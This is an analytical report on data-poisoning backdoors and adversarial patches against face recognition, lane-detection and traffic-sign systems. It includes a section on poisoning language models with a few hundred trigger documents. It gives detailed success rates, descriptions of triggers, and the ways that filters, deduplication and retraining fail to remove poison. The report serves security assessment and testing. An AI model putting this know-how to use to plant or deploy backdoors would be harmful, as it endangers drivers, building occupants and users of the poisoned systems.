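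RetinaFace finds faces in a single pass over the image. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region, so they learn differently from an image and its bounding boxes. An assessor would need test results from a two-stage detector before applying the RetinaFace rates to one in a car.

### Whether the number or the share matters

Doubling the clean data while the poison stays the same weakens the attack if its success depends on the share of data that is poisoned. If success depends on the number of poisoned samples instead, the extra data gives no protection, and the larger rows of the table above overstate what an attacker needs.

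For language models, the success of a poisoning attack seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, and with 100 the attack did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest models' training text but only 0.00016 percent of the largest models', which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

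Souly and colleagues also varied the spacing of the poison, putting poisoned examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth. Success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. This is some evidence against the forgetting explanation for face recognition, although the gaps there were longer, averaging about ten batches.

There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 250 to camera-based models. A physical trigger such as a pair of sunglasses looks different as light, angle and distance change, while a trigger phrase is always the same string of characters. The larger language models also learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text, but a vision developer may add images without enlarging the model. Vision models also train on the same images repeatedly. The backdoored face models went through their training set 70 times, which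 gave each poisoned image many chances to affect them.

Some evidence from vision points the same way. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) studied models that learn to match images with captions. At a fixed poisoning rate, the attack became effective once the dataset was large enough to contain enough poisoned examples, and its success then levelled off. The share of poisoned data was therefore not the only thing that mattered. But the poison was in the captions, and the attack needed more of it on a noisier dataset.

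Other results also show that the poisoning rate alone does not predict whether an attack will work. The 57 poisoned pictures in the sunglasses experiment by Chen and colleagues were about one in ten thousand training images, the same rate at which the corner patch failed in open-set recognition. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about images, several visual triggers did poorly at a rate of 1 percent and became reliable only at about 5 percent.

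Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a theory that helps explain such differences. They analyse a very simple model mathematically and ask how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts the input, when the attacker poisons only a small share π of one class. For a model that cannot learn new features, the required strength α follows

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

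and for a model that can, as modern networks do, it follows

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

An attacker who uses a hundredth as much poisoned data therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second. Both formulas fit the results of tests on small two-class image problems, such as telling ships from birds.

The authors present this as support for the language-model finding, but for a physical trigger it supports the opposite conclusion. An attacker can make a digital pattern stronger, while a given pair of sunglasses has a fixed appearance. For a trigger of fixed strength, the formulas imply a fixed minimum share of poisoned pictures, so their number would have to grow with the dataset. The attacker could avoid this by using a larger or stranger object. The results from Wenger and colleagues roughly fit this. When the attacker controlled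 less of the data, the tape and dot stickers became less effective, but the sunglasses and bandana did not. The small tattoos were an exception, since they also stayed effective.

To separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the training set, a test would have to keep the number fixed while adding clean images. Le Roux and colleagues instead reduced the number of poisoned images in a training set of constant size, so the number and the share fell together. Until someone runs the first kind of test on a face or driving model, an assessor should record both figures and not treat a very large dataset as a defence.

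### What data preparation does to the poison

Most developers remove duplicates before training. Exact matching cannot catch a trigger pasted onto 500 different faces, because no two files are the same. Software that finds near-duplicates could help if the attacker copied those faces from the same dataset, since each poisoned picture would closely match an original labeled with a different name. There would be no such match if the attacker photographed new people or replaced the original files. These are inferences from how the attacks work, and measuring how well deduplication removes physical triggers would help test them.

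The label check used to build the MS1MV2 face dataset is more promising against mislabelled pictures. It discards faces that differ too much from the others under the same name, so it relies on most of those pictures being genuine. In a set like the one with ten volunteers, where poisoned pictures outnumbered the target's real ones, it might discard the real ones. In FaceScrub, which has about 190 pictures per person, 50 poisoned pictures would be a clear minority and should stand out.

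Wenger and colleagues tested two filters that use the model's internal activity to detect poisoned pictures. Spectral Signatures, which searches for statistical outliers, found 41 to 45 percent of them. Activation Clustering, which groups pictures by the neurons they activate, found 41 to 54 percent on average but also flagged 58 to 74 percent of the clean pictures. Both methods assume that poisoned and clean pictures activate different neurons. With real objects as triggers, the neurons overlapped heavily, perhaps because the network already uses features such as glasses and cloth.

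Spectral Signatures found almost half of the poisoned pictures, but when the researchers deleted the pictures it flagged and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate fell by less than 2 percent. This is less surprising given that roughly 80 of the about 143 poisoned pictures would have remained, still some 16 percent of the training set and within the range that had worked before. A filter has to reduce the poison below the amount the attack needs, so the same filter might succeed against an attacker who had barely enough to begin with.

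Augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture to make a model more robust, did not stop these attacks. Wenger and colleagues flipped the pictures, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height. Le Roux and colleagues used random crops and flips. Augmentation alters the trigger along with the face, so the model trains on it in more positions, which may even help the model recognise the real object later.

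Faint pixel changes are probably more fragile than visible objects, as the cloaking results of Parlayıcı and colleagues suggest. An attacker who alters pixels has to predict how the developer will process the pictures, which is mostly unnecessary with a visible object such as sunglasses.

Retraining helps only if the new data is clean. A developer who trains a fresh model on the same poisoned images will plant the same backdoor again. Starting from a clean model doesn't prevent this, since Le Roux and colleagues backdoored clean face models by fine-tuning them on poisoned data. Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In the language models of Souly and colleagues, the backdoor weakened slowly over more than 1,700 additional training steps, and the speed varied with how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches. They had too few cases to find a pattern, so a developer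 cannot know in advance how many clean training steps will remove a backdoor.

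## Testing whether the trigger works in the complete system

After an attacker plants a backdoor, the trigger still has to reach the poisoned model. Other components may reject or alter the image first, and a physical trigger's appearance changes with lighting and angle. Researchers have measured both problems in some detail for face recognition. For driving and surveillance, the evidence comes from a few vehicle tests and a larger number of experiments on still images.

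### Twenty face recognition systems

In *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built 20 complete systems from two detectors, two antispoofing models and five extraction models. The team, from the French company Thales and the research institute Inria, published a revised version in 2026 as *SoK*. They tested 15 attack cases with different triggers and poisoned models. Each case used one poisoned model, except for an adversarial mask that needed none.

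The test pictures showed 256 people. Half of the 4,096 pictures were of live faces and half were of fakes. The researchers added the triggers digitally and compared more than 250,000 pairs of different people. Both faces in a pair carried the trigger, one standing for the accomplice at enrolment and the other for the attacker at the door. They then computed a survival rate for each attack:

$$\text{survival rate} = D \times L \times M$$

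*D* is the detection score, *L* is the share of detected faces that the antispoofing model accepts as live, and *M* is the share of pairs that falsely match after that. The detection score is average precision, which also falls when a detector draws boxes where there is no face, so it only approximates the share of faces found.

In one system, the extraction model had a backdoor with a small patch as its trigger. The detection score was 99.0 percent, 20.5 percent of the faces passed antispoofing, and 97.8 percent of the pairs matched:

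$$0.990 \times 0.205 \times 0.978 = 0.198$$

Nearly all of the loss came from the normal antispoofing model.

The best result in that system came from poisoning the detector. The researchers had trained it to misplace the eyes, nose and mouth, as if the face were tilted by 30 degrees, whenever it saw a wave pattern over the face. The alignment step then produced distorted faces. Nearly all of them passed antispoofing, and the extraction model, although it had no backdoor, could hardly tell them apart:

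$$0.974 \times 0.976 \times 0.983 = 0.934$$

When the researchers replaced only the antispoofing model, the same attack's survival rate fell from 93.4 to 0.9 percent, because the new model accepted just 1.6 percent of the distorted faces. A survival rate therefore applies only to the combination of models it was measured on, and an assessor cannot apply a published rate to another system, even one with the same detector.

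The wave is also hard to use in practice. It covers the whole face like a faint film, and Le Roux and colleagues call such patterns "hardly implementable in real life". Triggers that a person could carry or wear did worse on average over the 20 systems:

| Poisoned model | Trigger | Pass antispoofing | Pairs that match | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (sees the trigger as a face) | Patch | 20.4% | 95.3% | 19.4% |
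| Detector (sees the trigger as a face) | Wave | 76.7% | 98.6% | 74.8% |
| Detector (misplaces eyes and mouth) | Patch | 17.7% | 50.5% | 8.9% |
| Detector (misplaces eyes and mouth) | Wave | 49.4% | 76.1% | 36.5% |
| Antispoofing | Patch | 57.2% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Antispoofing | Glasses | 77.4% | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Antispoofing | Wave | 94.1% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Extraction | Patch | 20.3% | 97.6% | 19.7% |
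| Extraction | Wave | 76.1% | 87.4% | 64.1% |

These averages combine very different results. For the detector that misplaces the eyes and mouth, the average was 36.5 percent, but the attack survived 82 to 94 percent of the time with one antispoofing model and at most 10 percent with the other.

The formula also covers only the attacker's visit. If the operator runs the same antispoofing check at enrolment, the accomplice's picture has to pass it too, which makes the attack harder. However, an accomplice who is alone with an enrolment app can keep trying until a picture passes.

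### A column with the wrong label

In the 2026 paper's table for the system described above, the untouched antispoofing model has an oddly high "false rejection rate" of 96.0 percent on ordinary live faces. Taken literally, this figure means the system would turn away almost everybody.

The column almost certainly gives the share of faces that the model accepts. The 2025 version lists the averages of the same numbers under the heading "false acceptance rate". The rows for poisoned antispoofing models also support this reading. For fake faces without a trigger, the values are 7.9 to 21.0 percent, which are believable acceptance rates for models that accept 96 percent of live faces. If the column gave the share rejected, these models would reject 96 percent of live faces and accept most fakes, which is not believable.

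The survival rates don't depend on this column, since they use the acceptance rate for faces with the trigger. But the corrected reading shows that the antispoofing in this system was weak, since up to one fake in five got through without a trigger. The researchers used simple models that sort faces into live and fake, and they name this as one of the study's main limitations. A better commercial check might stop more of the triggers, or might reject fewer live faces with stickers on them, so the 20.5 percent could be too high or too low.

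### How much of the effect comes from the backdoor

Two people in identical glasses look more alike than two people without them, so some of the matches have little to do with a backdoor. The study's data allow a rough check. In the systems with a poisoned antispoofing model, the extraction model was normal, so its matches show the effect of the trigger's appearance alone.

With the small patch on both faces, the normal version of the extraction model MobileFaceNet matched 2.9 percent of pairs and the poisoned version matched 97.8 percent, so nearly all of the effect comes from the backdoor. With the wave, the normal model already matched 89.6 percent and the poisoned one 95.3 percent, so the backdoor added little. The comparison is not exact because the researchers used fake faces for one test and live faces for the other, but such a small gap would be weak evidence even if it were.

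The drawn-on glasses made normal extraction models match 24 to 80 percent of pairs, depending on the model. RobFaceNet, which had the highest rate, was also the most lenient without a trigger. It matched 14 percent of ordinary pairs of different people, compared with 0.7 percent for the strictest model, IR-SE-50. A false match rate of 14 percent would make a door system useless, so an operator would set a stricter threshold, which would probably remove many of the matches caused by glasses. A stricter threshold would do less against the patch, because a successful backdoor gives the two faces almost the same description.

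### Failures that tests of single models missed

One trigger was a small pattern computed to activate the antispoofing model strongly. When the researchers tested that model alone, every fake face with the pattern passed as live. In the complete systems, only 14.5 percent passed on average, barely more than the 12.4 percent without the pattern. The researchers suspect that the alignment step destroyed the pattern's fine detail.

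In another case, a poisoned extraction model performed normally on standard test sets, but inside a complete system it matched about 99 percent of all pairs, with or without a trigger. Any buyer who tried the system on a few colleagues would have noticed the problem. The researchers think that alignment activated the backdoor every time by altering the pictures, for example by adding grey padding at the edges.

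A smaller experiment added a picture-quality check before antispoofing. The patch's survival rate was 51.3 percent with the check and 19.8 percent without it. Adding a filter can't let more faces through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. The quality check still seems to be a poor defence, because it accepted 90.3 percent of the faces with the patch.

### Paper and sticky notes in front of a camera

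Le Roux and colleagues also printed triggers on white paper and showed them to a webcam. The detector that treats the trigger as a face reliably drew its box around the printed pattern, so the later stages received an image of the paper instead of the person. If the accomplice and the attacker both use the same printout, the survival rate is above 95 percent.

The 95 percent figure needs some caution, because the researchers don't give the number of attempts. In the digital tests, the same kind of patch attack survived at most 63 percent of the time in any system, and usually much less, because antispoofing stopped many attempts. The 95 percent may leave out attempts that failed earlier, since it comes with the condition that both people "manage" to enrol and verify.

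The detector trained to misplace the eyes and mouth was much less stable. As the camera ran, its output flickered between the correct and shifted positions. The researchers did not compute a survival rate.

Their most realistic test used a beige sticky note. The extraction model they poisoned with photographs of the note had an attack success rate of 100 percent in digital tests. They then built a complete system around the model and photographed 10 people with a real note nine times over two days, producing more than 50 pairs of faces per day.

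The survival rate was about 70 percent when both pictures in a pair came from the same day, but about 20 percent when they came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

The lower figure applies to most attacks, because an accomplice enrols first and the others come days or months later. A 20 percent success rate may still be enough at an unguarded door, where attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, five of them would give a 67 percent chance of at least one success. They probably aren't independent, because if the hallway lighting makes one attempt fail, it will likely make the next one fail too.

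The test also used only about 50 pairs, so chance alone could move a rate of 70 percent by about 13 points in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger because the same 10 people appear repeatedly.

The note also failed when people handled it carelessly or drew on it:

- a hand covered two or more of its sides
- someone crossed it out with a pen, drew over two or more sides or drew a large circle on it
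- someone squeezed it, so that light fell on it unevenly

The backdoor seems to need clean edges and a large beige area. A guard may well notice someone carefully holding a blank sticky note up to a camera.

### Lane detection on two vehicles

In the best-known vehicle test, from 2022, Han and colleagues tried their poisoned lane-detection models on two research vehicles, using a pair of traffic cones as the trigger. One vehicle was a development car for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and the other was a small unmanned ground vehicle. Each had a front camera. The test sites were a car park and an ordinary road.

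With real cones on the ground, the models marked the lane as running in the wrong direction. The attack worked at several distances between the cones and the camera. In one run, the system identified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the small vehicle turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This is stronger evidence than a mislabelled photograph because the error passed through the driving software and affected how the vehicle moved.

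The crash is unsurprising given the size of the errors. A typical error for the poisoned models is 24 degrees, which puts a car about four metres to the side after ten metres, more than the width of a normal lane. At 36 kilometres an hour, the car covers the ten metres in one second.

The experiment shows that a physical backdoor can steer a vehicle off the road, but Han and colleagues present the road results only as pictures and videos. They don't report how many runs they made or how many failed, so readers can't compute a success rate. The vehicles were test platforms, not production cars.

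### Object detectors in 2026

Newer research on object detectors has focused on making triggers more practical. Two papers from 2026 measured the effects of changing the trigger's size or position, or of using a real object as the trigger.

To show a weakness in earlier attacks, *DETOUR* trains a detector to mislabel every object in the picture when a patch is present, keeping the patch in the same place throughout training. The attack succeeded 85 percent of the time with the patch in that place, but only 4 percent of the time when averaged over positions across the whole picture. An attacker at the roadside cannot choose where in the frame an object will appear, so the 4 percent figure is much closer to what a real attack would achieve.

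The trigger's size also mattered. A patch that was 50 pixels wide in training worked 87 percent of the time at that size, about 70 percent at 100 pixels and less than 10 percent at 10 pixels. An object that looks 50 pixels wide from ten metres away looks about 10 pixels wide from fifty metres, so a car could be very close before such a trigger worked.

To avoid these problems, the researchers photographed a mug from many angles and inserted it into training pictures at different sizes and positions. They report large improvements over earlier attacks. Although the mug is a real object, the main comparison adds it digitally to still pictures from COCO, a public image collection, so it doesn't test the effects of glare, motion blur or a hand covering part of the mug. The attacker also needs complete control of the training and a very high poisoning rate.

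Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) came closer to a physical test in *BadDet+*. They trained four detectors to overlook traffic signs with a blue square on them, using training pictures with the square pasted on digitally. They then tested the detectors on new pictures with pasted squares and on photographs of physical signs with real ones. Besides poisoning the data, their attacker controls the training procedure and penalises the model for recognising a sign with the trigger. For comparison, the last column gives the results of a simpler attack that only poisons the data.

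| Detector | Pasted trigger | Photographed sign | Photographed sign, poisoned data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 1% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 36% |

When the trigger was physical, the share of signs missed fell by 13 points for DINO and by 27 to 34 points for the other three detectors. An attacker who could only poison the data did much worse against every detector except DINO, and had almost no success against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector.

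Dunnett and colleagues also found that a standard measure exaggerates the success of attacks that change a sign's label. A detector can draw two boxes around one object and label them differently. Studies usually count the attack as a success if one of the boxes has the attacker's label. In one test of an older attack on Faster R-CNN, the detector gave the attacker's label to 94 percent of the photographed signs, but it also gave the correct label to 99 percent of them. Software that uses the detector's output would have to choose between the two labels, and might well choose correctly. With the new method, the detector gave the attacker's label to 90 percent of the signs and the correct label to 27 percent.

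That study uses separate photographs, without tracking or a moving car. For surveillance, Dunnett and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues in which a particular T-shirt makes a detector overlook the person wearing it. A T-shirt folds and turns as its wearer walks, so an assessor would want results from continuous video and from the alarm software that uses the detections.

### What successive frames do to a trigger

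A camera in real use produces many frames per second. Whether this helps or hinders the attacker depends on how the system combines them.

A door lock may open as soon as one frame matches, so a backdoor that works only occasionally may be enough. The attacker can tilt the sticky note back and forth until a frame matches. An operator can make this harder by requiring several matching frames in a row and limiting the number of attempts.

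A tracker in a car works the other way. Because it tolerates missing detections, a backdoor has to suppress the object for many frames. Suppose that the tracker drops a sign after ten frames without a detection, and that the backdoor hides the sign in 60 percent of frames, roughly the lowest result for the photographed signs. If the frames were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be

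$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or less than 1 percent. At 85 percent, the result for DINO, it would be about 20 percent.

But frames are not independent. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a trigger that works in one will usually work in the next. If the trigger worked in either all ten frames or none, the chances would stay at 60 and 85 percent. The true chances lie between these figures and the ones that assume independence. That range is far too wide to use in a safety argument, and only a test on continuous video can narrow it.

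The result also depends on the tracker's rules. If the sign carries the trigger from the moment it comes into view, the tracker may never start following it and so have no track to maintain. As the car gets closer, the trigger grows in the picture, so the backdoor may start or stop working on the way. Le Roux and colleagues saw a backdoor switch on and off with printed patterns even in front of an ordinary webcam.

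To evade a surveillance alarm, an intruder has to stay hidden almost the whole time. If the system analyses ten frames a second, someone who spends ten seconds in front of the camera appears in 100 frames. If the backdoor works in 95 percent of them, the system still detects a person in about five. Those five will set off an alarm that reacts to single detections, but perhaps not one that requires several in a row. Operators often require several in a row to avoid false alarms, which also makes the attack easier.

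### What other sensors can correct

A second sensor helps if it measures what the camera got wrong and can override the camera. In the crash into the trees, a lidar or radar that could trigger emergency braking might have stopped the vehicle, even though it could not have corrected the lane error. A map that showed a right-hand bend might have exposed that error earlier. Neither would help much with a misread temporary speed-limit sign.

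How the developer combines the sensors is just as important, because a car with three kinds of sensor doesn't necessarily have three independent checks. If separate models process the camera and lidar data and a later step compares their results, a backdoor in the camera model doesn't affect the lidar model. But if a single model is trained on all the data with one set of labels, poisoned labels could teach it to ignore the lidar whenever the trigger is in view. This follows from how such models learn, and it would be worth testing.

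Few measurements test this reasoning. Han and colleagues attacked camera-based lane detection in vehicle tests, and Dunnett and colleagues scored single pictures. Neither study reports a success rate for a system with tracking and several sensors. The closed-loop driving tests of 2023 did not involve backdoors, but they are a good reason to expect lower success rates on the road than in the tables, and to expect that a determined attacker could recover some of the difference.

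### Innocent objects that act as triggers

An ordinary object makes a good trigger because nobody finds it suspicious, but similar objects may turn up when no attacker is present. In an experiment by Wenger and colleagues, hats and headbands activated a backdoor whose intended trigger was a bandana. Once a system is in use, such accidental activations can cause unplanned harm.

Most studies report how often the trigger works but give less detail on what else sets off the backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues list the ways the sticky note failed, but they don't report how many times envelopes, beige phone cases or bandages set off the backdoor.

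Han and colleagues searched traffic datasets and did not find their cone arrangement, but this gives only limited reassurance that the trigger won't occur by chance. Their experiments used a dataset with about 6,400 annotated road scenes. If an arrangement never appears in 6,400 scenes, its true frequency is probably below about one in 2,100, and a large fleet passes that many scenes very quickly. Cones also fall over, so roadworks may produce something close to the trigger. Only a test with many cone arrangements would show how similar an arrangement must be to activate the backdoor.

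### What to demand of a test

Anyone who claims that a trigger works, or that a system resists it, should have tested the complete system in the configuration the customer will use. They should report the pass rate at every stage, with and without the trigger. The 93.4 and 0.9 percent results came from systems that differed in one model, so changing the supplier of that model is a reason to repeat the test. For a car, the complete system includes tracking, the other sensors and the planner, and the test should report what the car did.

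Testers should also show the same objects to a model without a backdoor. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of two people wearing the same glasses for the effect of a backdoor.

Testers should hold the sessions on different days. For face recognition, the accomplice should enrol on one day and the attackers should come on others, at different times and in different weather if the camera is near a window. Testers should report same-day results separately, state the number of people and attempts, and count the failures, including those that happened before the image reached the poisoned model.

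Finally, the testers should count how many innocent objects activate the backdoor, starting with things that resemble the trigger and then moving on to whatever people normally wear or carry at that site. The number of trials limits what they can claim. If none of 300 independent trials activates the backdoor, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, but a door used 2,000 times a day could still have up to 20 accidental activations daily.

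## When an attacker would choose a backdoor over an adversarial patch

A backdoor that works in the complete system is worth planting only if the attacker has no easier way to get the same result. The closest alternative is an adversarial patch, which is also an object that someone wears or sticks on something but requires no access to the training data. Patches have usually failed against commercial cars, but in face recognition an adversarial mask has done slightly better than some backdoors.

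### Choosing the pattern or choosing the object

Both attackers want a model *f* with weights θ to give the output *y*ₜ whenever an object *p* appears in the picture *x*. Someone who makes a patch has to accept the weights as they are and search for a pattern that produces this output:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, l(f_{\theta}(x \oplus p),\, y_t) \,\big]$$

Here *x* ⊕ *p* is the picture with the pattern on it, *l* is the distance between the model's output and the one the attacker wants, and 𝔼 is the average over many pictures. A backdoor attacker instead chooses *p* first, then uses poisoned pictures to change θ.

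An attacker searching for a patch can therefore find only patterns that the model already responds to. If nothing that looks like ordinary sunglasses produces the desired output, the attacker has to use something stranger. A backdoor attacker can start with ordinary sunglasses and have the model learn to respond to them during training, although the choice of object is still limited, as the weak results for earrings showed.

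A patch attacker also needs information about the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of patches that misdirect robots, considers two kinds of attacker. One has the model's internals and can calculate how each change to the patch affects the output. The other can only submit pictures and instructions and observe the robot's planned actions. An attacker with neither kind of access has to compute the patch on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one.

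| | Backdoor | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training data, training process or stored weights | No access to training |
| Knowledge of the model | Little, if the attacker poisons data | Internals, repeated queries or a good substitute model |
| Look of the object | The attacker chooses it, within limits | The computation largely determines it |
| Reliability on first use | An insider can test the finished model; an outsider often can't | Poor, unless the attacker can rehearse on the same product |
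| Many copies of one model | Works on all of them | Works on all of them, and sometimes on other models |
| Model updates | Can survive, especially if the poisoned data stays in use | May stop working, but the attacker can compute a new patch |
| Traces | An ordinary object on camera; poisoned data or weights in the developer's files | A strange pattern on camera; nothing in the developer's files |

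The difference in appearance between adversarial patches and backdoor triggers may be shrinking. *Hidden in Plain Sight* uses an image generator to make its patches look natural, so a guard who watches for garish patterns may miss newer patches.

The evidence on how model updates affect these attacks is indirect. Patches often fail on models they were not computed for, and an updated model is partly a new model, so an update may stop a patch from working. If the developer retrains on clean data, the backdoor attacker needs access again, while the patch attacker only needs to recompute the patch.

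The traces an attack leaves matter most to insiders. Poisoned files can stay in an archive for years, along with a record of who added them, whereas a patch caught on a recording may reveal the attack but doesn't implicate anyone at the developer.

### A mask that needs an insider but no poisoned model

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* presents the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), which uses a printed adversarial pattern that covers part of the face, usually around the eyes. Despite its name, FIBA does not change the model.

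The idea came from an experiment on 1,000 pairs of pictures, each showing two different people. The researchers covered the same part of both faces and measured how similar an extraction model's descriptions of them became. Covering the eyes and nose made different people look much more alike to the model, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. The attack uses this weakness in three steps:

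1. The attacker computes a pattern that makes the model describe all faces wearing it in nearly the same way.
2. An insider enrols while wearing the pattern.
3. Anyone who wears the same pattern can then match the insider's entry.

The last two steps are the same as for a backdoor in open-set face recognition. The attacker doesn't need photographs of the people who will later use the pattern. An earlier enrolment attack needed them, and its success rate fell almost to zero when ten attackers shared one entry.

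To find out how much the enrolment contributes, the researchers also tested an ordinary patch that the attacker wears only at the door, after the insider has enrolled with a bare face. It succeeded 82 to 97 percent of the time on the substitute model used to compute it, but between 0.2 and 85 percent of the time on five other models. With the same substitute model and source pictures, FIBA succeeded every time on the substitute model and at least 92 percent of the time on the other five.

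The likely reason is that an ordinary patch has to make every attacker resemble one particular real face. FIBA only has to make the attackers and the insider resemble each other, which they can do by all looking like the pattern. FIBA was still sensitive to the pictures used to compute the pattern, and with lower-quality ones its success rate on unfamiliar models fell as low as 52 percent.

The researchers then tested five commercial face recognition services. For the physical test, five volunteers enrolled as insiders and five others acted as attackers, which gave 25 insider-attacker pairs.

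| Service | Pattern added digitally | Printed pattern at enrolment and verification |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 56% |
| Tencent | 43% | 32% |
| Huawei | 19% | 8% |

On three devices with liveness checks, FIBA succeeded for 13 of 25 pairs (SenseTime), all 25 (Hikvision) and 5 (MoreDian). (The paper gives the first result as 42 percent, but 13 out of 25 is 52 percent.) When the attackers also wore ordinary face masks, all 25 pairs succeeded on every device, because the masks hid most of what still distinguished one person from another. Attackers could adjust the pattern up to three times, so these figures overstate how often the attack works on the first try.

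In further tests with the ArcSoft service, FIBA worked more than 95 percent of the time in different lighting and more than 85 percent of the time at camera angles of up to 20 degrees. FIBA looks much more reliable than the sticky-note backdoor, which did far worse when the pictures came from different days. But ArcSoft was one of the two most vulnerable services, so the same changes in light and angle might lower FIBA's success rate more on other services.

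The researchers reported their findings to the vendors and suggested that systems ask people to take off face masks. They also retrained a model to resist the pattern. This helped at first, but the model then became worse at recognising ordinary faces and the protection faded.

### FIBA and backdoors in the same system

Le Roux and colleagues rebuilt FIBA and tested it in the same 20 face recognition systems as their backdoors, which gives the closest direct comparison. These are the results for one system:

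| Attack | Detection score | Pass antispoofing | Pairs that match | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIBA mask, no poisoned model | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |
| Backdoor in extraction model, small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Backdoor in extraction model, FIBA-type mask | 98.6% | 20.4% | 97.9% | 19.7% |
| Backdoor in antispoofing model, glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
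| Backdoor in detector, patch | 99.9% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% |

FIBA survived more often than the extraction backdoors in all 20 systems, at rates of 21.9 to 26.3 percent, compared with 17.7 to 23.5 percent for patch-type backdoors that the extraction model had learned. This small lead comes from antispoofing, where more of the faces wearing FIBA's pattern passed as live. The 20 systems share only nine models, so their results are not independent.

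The third row shows that poisoning raised the match rate only slightly once the pattern covered the eyes. With a similar mask as the trigger, a backdoored extraction model matched 97.9 percent of pairs, less than one percentage point more than the normal model.

An attacker who already has an accomplice at enrolment therefore gains almost nothing by also poisoning the extraction model, unless the object has to look ordinary. Le Roux and colleagues describe the FIBA pattern as bigger and more conspicuous than their own patches. A guard supervising enrolment would probably stop someone wearing a printed pattern around the eyes, but might accept ordinary glasses.

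Poisoning the detector or the antispoofing model is more useful to an attacker, since both attacks survived more than twice as often as FIBA in this system. An attacker who poisons the antispoofing model may also not need an accomplice.

### Patches against commercial cars

Most published patch attacks on traffic signs have targeted academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. All three use stickers meant to stop a car from detecting a sign.

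The researchers did not have access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers using two public object detectors as substitutes. They put the stickers on stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour speed-limit signs in an empty rooftop car park, then drove each car past three times. Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model.

The attack succeeded on all three runs in two of the 30 combinations and failed on all three in the other 28. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models.

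Each combination either worked in every run or failed in every run, which the average doesn't show. An attacker who rented the vulnerable car for a day could therefore find out which sticker worked and then use it with some confidence. But three successes in three runs don't prove that the sticker always works, and the true rate could be as low as about 37 percent.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

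They suggest that one reason for the failures is a feature they call spatial memorisation, in which the car stores a detected sign's type and position until it has driven past. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign after about three seconds.

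This memory cannot fully explain why the stickers failed. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, while the car on which two attacks worked had it. They probably also failed because the cars' models differ from the public detectors.

The slow test speed may also have favoured the cars. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and it may need to detect the sign for only one of those seconds to store it. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers the same distance in less than four seconds, so the sticker has to work for a much shorter time.

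### Whether the sign memory would also stop a backdoor

Wang and colleagues express the effect of the memory mathematically. Suppose that a car approaches a sign in *m* stages, each long enough for it to store what it detects, and that an attack works in stage *j* with probability *fⱼ*. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work in every stage. To create a false one, it only has to work once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

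If an attack has a 50 percent chance of working in each of five stages, it hides a sign about 3 percent of the time, because it must work in all five, and creates a false one about 97 percent of the time, because it must work in only one. The same calculation was applied to printed stickers measured outdoors at different distances. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attacks' average success rates fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent, from 87.1 to 45.1 percent and from 47.5 to 5.2 percent.

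According to Wang and colleagues, the memory's effect does not depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. The effect should not depend on how the attacker made the model fail either, so the memory should also weaken a backdoor that hides signs. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, backdoored detectors missed 60 to 85 percent of photographed signs with a physical trigger. Over five independent stages, those rates would fall to about 8 and 44 percent. The stages are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

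A backdoor that makes a car see a sign that isn't there would benefit from the car's memory of signs. One of the patch attacks has a version that creates a false sign with a printed poster. Its calculated chance of success on unfamiliar models is 64.2 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the version that hides a sign. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, so the 64.2 percent is a prediction from academic models. Memory could help or hinder a backdoor that makes the car read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, because the car could store either reading.

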